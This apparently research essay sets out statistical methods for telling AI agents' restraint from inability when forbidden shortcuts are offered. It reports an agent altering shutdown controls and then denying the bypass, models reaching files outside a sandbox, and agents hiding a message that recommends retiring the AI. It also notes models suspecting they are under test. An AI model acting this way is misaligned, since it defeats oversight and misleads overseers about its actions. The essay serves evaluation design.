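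But the 8.1% doesn't measure how many agents could use the shortcut, because the official procedure still worked and they had little need for anything else. When the procedure was blocked, agents took a forbidden shortcut more than twice as often as they took a permitted one when the procedure worked. Since more than nine in ten agents left even a permitted shortcut unused, most of the non-use in the baseline probably comes from lack of need, not restraint.

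The untested combination, in which the shortcut is permitted and nothing else works, would be the most informative about ability, because an agent trying to finish the task has every reason to use the shortcut. If a model then took it in 20 of 21 runs but never did when the same shortcut was forbidden, neither inability nor lack of need could explain the difference.

Measuring ability matters most for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the two models that never took a shortcut. Each had 21 runs in which the shortcut was permitted and useful, and neither took it, so no run shows that either model could carry it out. Inability is an unlikely explanation in the cloud credits task, where the workspace includes a tool for transferring credits. It is more plausible in tasks where the agent has to get around a shutdown control.

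An experimenter also has to check that the agent has noticed the permission. In one run of the permitted condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have shut down a training run. It then reported that it had not bypassed them because doing so was "explicitly outside the sanctioned preservation protocol". If other agents also thought the shortcut was still forbidden, the 8.1% figure understates how often they would use a shortcut they knew was allowed.

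### Mistaken beliefs about what is possible

An agent may also hold back because it wrongly expects to fail. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, examined two models working on long technical tasks with many separate goals. The agents sometimes declared a goal impossible when summarizing their progress. One model later achieved the goal in 10.6% of the cases where it had made this judgment (43 cases), and the other in 13.7% (18 cases).

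The judgments were somewhat informative. In runs without one, the models achieved the same goals more often, 21.8% and 28.7% of the time. Part of the gap arises because these figures count success at any point in a run, while the lower ones count only success after the judgment, when less time was left. The goals that the models never achieved may also have been possible.

An agent that underestimates its chance of success can look restrained. Suppose an agent would succeed in 90% of its attempts. It multiplies a gain of 5 by the chance of success it expects, then subtracts a reluctance of 2. If it knows its true chance, the balance is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and it tries in 92% of runs. If it thinks its chance is 20%, the balance is 1 − 2 = −1 and it tries in 27%. The capability curve may be the same in both cases, because an agent told to make the edit may try despite its doubts. Comparing that curve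 with uptake would then suggest that the agent was holding back on principle.

The experimenter could ask the agent, in separate runs, how likely it is to succeed at each level. A more direct test is to tell it that earlier runs completed the edit 90 times out of 100. If it then uses the option more often, it had probably been expecting to fail. The sentence might also sound like encouragement, so the experimenter should also test a sentence with a similar tone but no success rate. Knowing whether the agent expected to fail matters because an agent that holds back out of false pessimism may start using the option after a single success.

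### A highly capable model at the easy end

Results from the strongest current models cover the easy end of the difficulty range, where inability is least likely. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in it. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

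Inability probably doesn't explain the drop from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, since a more capable successor should be able to use outside files in at least as many scenarios. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1, a version between the two, exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. But a more capable model may also need outside files less often, just as it may have less need to cheat on fixed benchmarks, where cheating rates have fallen. Running Mythos 5.2 with permission to use those files would help show how much of the drop comes from restraint.

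It is harder to rule out that the agent suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

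The two figures come from different tests, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Even if the 96% also applied in the weakened sandbox, the overall rate wouldn't show whether the model's suspicions affected its behavior. A model that used outside files in 3.1% of scenarios regardless of its suspicions would produce the observed rate. So would a model that never used them when it suspected a test but used them in 78% of the remaining scenarios, since 78% of 4% is 3.1%.

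Telling models that they are being evaluated seems to change their behavior slightly. When Qi and colleagues told models this and the normal tool was permanently broken, use of the risky tool fell in about three-fifths of the combinations of model and field. When the failure was temporary, use rose as often as it fell. The small effect is only mildly reassuring, because it would also be small if the models were already behaving as if they were being tested.

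Experimenters can instead compare runs in which the agent voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their agents' responses and readable reasoning summaries and found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 runs, though the agents may have had suspicions they didn't express. With a model like Mythos 5.2, runs without suspicion are the rare ones. If 96% of runs include a suspicious thought, an experimenter needs about 2,500 runs to collect 100 without one.

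## How many runs a flat curve needs

Even when the agent doesn't suspect a test, establishing restraint takes more runs than most experiments include. The experimenter has to show that the agent rarely takes the option when it is easy, and that this rate hardly changes as the option gets harder. These rates are near zero, so the agent may not take the option even once in a few dozen runs.

### What zero events rule out

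If an agent takes the extreme option at a true rate π, the chance that it leaves the option unused in n independent runs is (1 − π)^n. The highest rate still compatible with such a result is the one at which this chance is 2.5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This is the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, on small medical trials, derives a one-sided version with 0.05 in place of 0.025, which gives slightly lower limits. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three", a common shortcut in drug safety that puts the limit at 3/n. After 300 runs the shortcut gives 1% and the exact two-sided formula gives 1.2%, but after three runs the shortcut gives a useless 100%.

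The table applies the exact formula to the sample sizes of two studies described earlier.

| Runs without uptake | Upper limit | Where this sample size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | One model on one version of a task (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) |
| 10 | 31% | One model at one level of a game, as honest play gets harder (Roth and colleagues) |
| 21 | 16% | One model on all seven tasks with the official procedure blocked (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) |
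| 30 | 12% | One model at one level of the hidden answer file (Roth and colleagues) |
| 168 | 2.2% | One model on all versions of all tasks (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) |
| 300 | 1.2% | Neither study |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, so their average rates are probably below 2.2%. But most of those runs gave them little reason to take one. For the 21 runs where the official procedure was blocked, the upper limit on the rate is 16%. The average can also hide a high rate in one of the 56 combinations of task and version, because each combination gets only three runs. A model that takes the shortcut 40% of the time in one combination, and never in the others, would still take no shortcuts in all 168 runs about a fifth of the time.

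Far fewer runs are enough to show that a prohibition makes a difference. If an agent takes the option in all five runs when it is permitted and in none of five when it is forbidden, a split that complete would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But with only five forbidden runs, the upper limit on how often the agent takes the forbidden option is still 52%, so these runs can't show that the prohibition nearly always works.

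### When no significant fall appears

Finding no significant fall in uptake doesn't show that the curve is flat. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the curve were flat. The data may be unsurprising because the curve is flat, or because there are too few runs to reveal a slope.

The agent in the earlier example takes the option in 12% of runs when it is trivial and 2% when it requires two steps. With ten runs at each level, an exact test would detect this fall in fewer than 1% of experiments, and in nearly a quarter of experiments the agent wouldn't take the option at either level. An experimenter hoping for a flat curve is therefore almost certain to get one with so few runs. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to replication projects that count a second non-significant result as confirming the first,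 because such a "success" is nearly always possible with a small enough sample.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result of this kind, a nonsignificant correlation of −0.16 across six models. The paper correctly calls it inconclusive, because the 95% interval ran from about −0.85 to 0.70.

The experimenter can work out in advance how many runs would reveal the fall. For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs needed at each level is about

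n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 12% and 2%, the formula gives (0.707 + 0.298)² / 0.01, or about 100 runs per level. An exact test needs about 120. With 100 runs per level, the agent whose restraint depends on how hard the option is would take it about 12 times at the easy level and twice at the harder one, while an agent with a flat 2% rate would take it about twice at each.

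Even this design misses a real fall one time in five, so a non-significant result is only indirect evidence that the curve is flat.

### Testing for flatness

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses the smallest change that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the real change is at least that large, and the data have to rule out both an increase and a decrease of that size or more.

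*Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) illustrates this with invented heart rates of deer while walking and during the mating season, treating any difference under 10 beats a minute as unimportant. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which many researchers would wrongly report as no difference. In one version of the example, two one-sided tests rule out differences of 10 beats or more in either direction, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.01. In the other, one of the p-values is 0.437, so the data are inconclusive and the researcher needs more. Researchers can do the same check with a 90% confidence interval, which has to lie entirely between −10 and 10.

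The method also works for slopes. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (Dixon and Pechmann, 2005) applied it to animal populations, counting a trend as negligible if the population would take more than 20 years to halve or double. Only one of the four amphibian populations it examined provided significant evidence of no trend.

For an uptake curve, an experimenter might call a slope negligible if the odds of taking the option change by less than a factor of two between zero and eight extra steps, or less than 0.087 in log-odds per step. Suppose there are five evenly spaced levels and the true curve is perfectly flat. To have an 80% chance of showing that the slope is negligible, the experimenter needs about 115 runs per level if the agent takes the option half the time, but about 1,450 if it takes it 2% of the time. Allowing a change of up to 0.25 in log-odds per step reduces the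 1,450 to about 175, but then a fall from 2% to about 0.3% over the eight steps would also count as negligible.

A margin set in percentage points can be too wide when the starting rate is low. With a margin of five points, for example, even a drop from 2% to zero would count as negligible.

### Floor effects and log-odds

When rates are already close to zero, they have no room to fall visibly, so a steep curve can look flat. This is a floor effect. Log-odds make changes near the floor comparable with changes elsewhere, because doubling an agent's odds of cheating adds about 0.7 to the log-odds wherever the agent started. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. A rise from 33% to 50% also roughly doubles them, from 1:2 to 1:1, though it is much larger in percentage points.

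Using log-odds doesn't make up for the missing information, though. Detecting the rise from 33% to 50% takes about 140 runs per condition, and detecting the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. The next table shows the same problem for an agent with an effort penalty of 1 per step, so that two extra steps always lower its log-odds by 2.

| Uptake at the easier level | Uptake two steps later | Runs per level for 80% power |
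|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | about 22 |
| 12% | 1.8% | about 100 |
| 1.8% | 0.25% | about 660 |

If the agent never takes the option at any level, the curve's slope can't be estimated, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. The experimenter can then report only an upper limit on the rate at each level.

Changing the experiment is often more efficient than adding runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test without failures favours one failure rate over another. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 trials without a failure only double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and it takes 458 to multiply them by ten. The number of trials needed depends on how far apart the two hypotheses put the rates, so a procedure that separates them well needs very few.

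Raising the gain makes it possible to tell apart the two agents compared earlier, one with a reluctance of 7 and the other with a veto in 98% of runs. No number of runs at a gain of 3 would distinguish them, but at a gain of 10, the agent with the veto is about 20 times as likely as the other to leave the option unused in a single run.

### Twelve factors in 600,000 runs

The largest experiment of this kind varied many features of a scenario at once. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces for *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study published in April. They registered their questions and analysis in advance and collected 628,653 runs. In each workplace, the model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message to the chief executive that recommends discontinuing the AI.

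The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that plans for its goals, such as a threat of replacement or human oversight. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about acting independently. The model for the chance of an unsanctioned action was

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

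F₁ is the setting of the first factor, such as whether there is a threat, and c₁(F₁) is the amount this setting adds to the log-odds. Each pair of model and workplace has its own baseline b. This is the same logistic function as in the uptake formula, with 12 factors in place of gain, reluctance and effort.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the company's, and telling it to avoid actions people wouldn't want had some of the largest effects. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from one workplace where a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which the researchers counted as unsanctioned. When they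 left out that workplace and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank considerably for the more capable half of the models.

None of the 12 factors was meant to change how hard the action is. The closest is whether the action would work. In one scenario, for example, the user's calendar shows a meeting later that day with the person due to receive an email, so withholding the email wouldn't keep anything from that person. An agent that weighs outcomes should mostly stop taking an action that can't achieve its purpose, but this factor had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behaviour, but they warn that the cues were subtle and that they don't know what the models believed.

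If models respond so little to whether an action works, they may also respond little to how much effort it takes. Their uptake curves would then be flat whether or not they were restrained.

The counts for GPT-5 show that a low rate in some scenarios can be a poor guide to the rate in others. The model took no unsanctioned action in 5,309 runs across ten of the workplaces, which puts the upper limit on its rate in those workplaces at 0.07%. In the eleventh, where it has to flag a wrong automated decision while compiling a review, it failed to flag the decision in 30% of 2,248 runs. Some of those failures may be confusion about the task rather than misconduct. But even if only a tenth were deliberate, the rate would be about 3%, far above the limit from the other ten.

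### Tuning a scenario until the agent misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they revised the scenarios until some occurred. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers select a scenario because it produced misbehaviour and then treat the misbehaviour as a finding about what the scenario contains.

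Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the agent is threatened with replacement, and runs each version 20 times. The agent's true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. In about four out of five such searches, the worst version will show at least three cases, or 15%, by luck. The researcher keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it 20 more times. Because of regression to the mean, the expected result is now one case, or 5%, and it would be the same if the threat had stayed in place. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the threat had tripled the rate.

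Fresh runs of both versions would remove this error. They wouldn't help if the researcher had found wording that does provoke the agent, but only when combined with the threat. To reduce that problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random models and combinations of factors. Some bias may remain, because they oversampled the settings they expected to cause trouble. For instance, three-quarters of the runs included a goal conflict, so the revisions were tuned mainly to scenarios with one.

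In a difficulty experiment, the same mistake would create a false slope. An experimenter who revises the easiest level until the agent cheats, and only then builds the harder levels, should expect less cheating at those levels even if difficulty has no effect. Experimenters should therefore test revisions at randomly chosen levels.

### Averages of sharp thresholds

Pooling models or scenarios gives more runs, but the pooled curve may not describe any of them. Suppose each of five models takes the option in every run up to some number of steps and never beyond it.

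| Model's limit | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 steps | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Average uptake falls by 20 points per level, although no individual model's uptake falls gradually. The model with a limit of five steps never uses a six-step option but always uses a four-step one, so making the option slightly easier can raise that model's uptake far more than the average suggests. Qwen and Kimi had thresholds this sharp in the word game with the hidden answer file.

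Toxicologists have the same difficulty with doses. According to *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, differences between people smooth a population's response and can hide individual thresholds. In psychology, *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by Estes that infinitely many different sets of individual learning curves could produce the same average. If people each discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average rises gradually.

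The remedy is to plot each model on each task separately, and to give each model-task pair its own baseline in any pooled analysis, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Separate baselines let the curves drop at different points without flattening the pooled slope. They don't help if one model's threshold varies from run to run, because each run tests the agent at only one level of difficulty.

### A protocol

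An experiment on one model could follow these steps:

1. **Levels.** Use 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 extra steps, where zero means a single trivial action. Keep the permitted route, the wording of the rule and the visibility of the option the same throughout. Finish all revisions first, and discard the runs used for them.
2. **Runs per level.** With the option forbidden, do 300 runs at the easiest level and 100 at each of the others, spread over at least ten tasks. If the true curve is flat at 2%, these 700 runs will usually show that each step changes the log-odds by less than about 0.3. Runs on the same task tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats its own sample-size calculations as approximate because they assume independence.
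3. **Comparison runs.** At each level, add 50 runs in which the option is permitted, as a control, and 50 in which the agent is told to take it, for the capability curve.
4. **Randomization.** Draw the task, level and rule at random for each run, and start every run in a fresh session. A provider may update a model during the experiment. If all the easy runs came first, the update could look like an effect of difficulty.
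5. **Logging.** Record separately whether the agent saw the option, attempted it and completed it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases under one kind of pressure, while successful violations occurred in 41%. The two figures come from different test conditions, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.
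6. **Predictions.** Before the first counted run, publish the curve that each explanation predicts, the largest slope that will count as flat, and the main statistical test. An experimenter who picks the margin after seeing the data can make almost any curve pass. Report later changes too, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they dropped three models that turned out to be too expensive.
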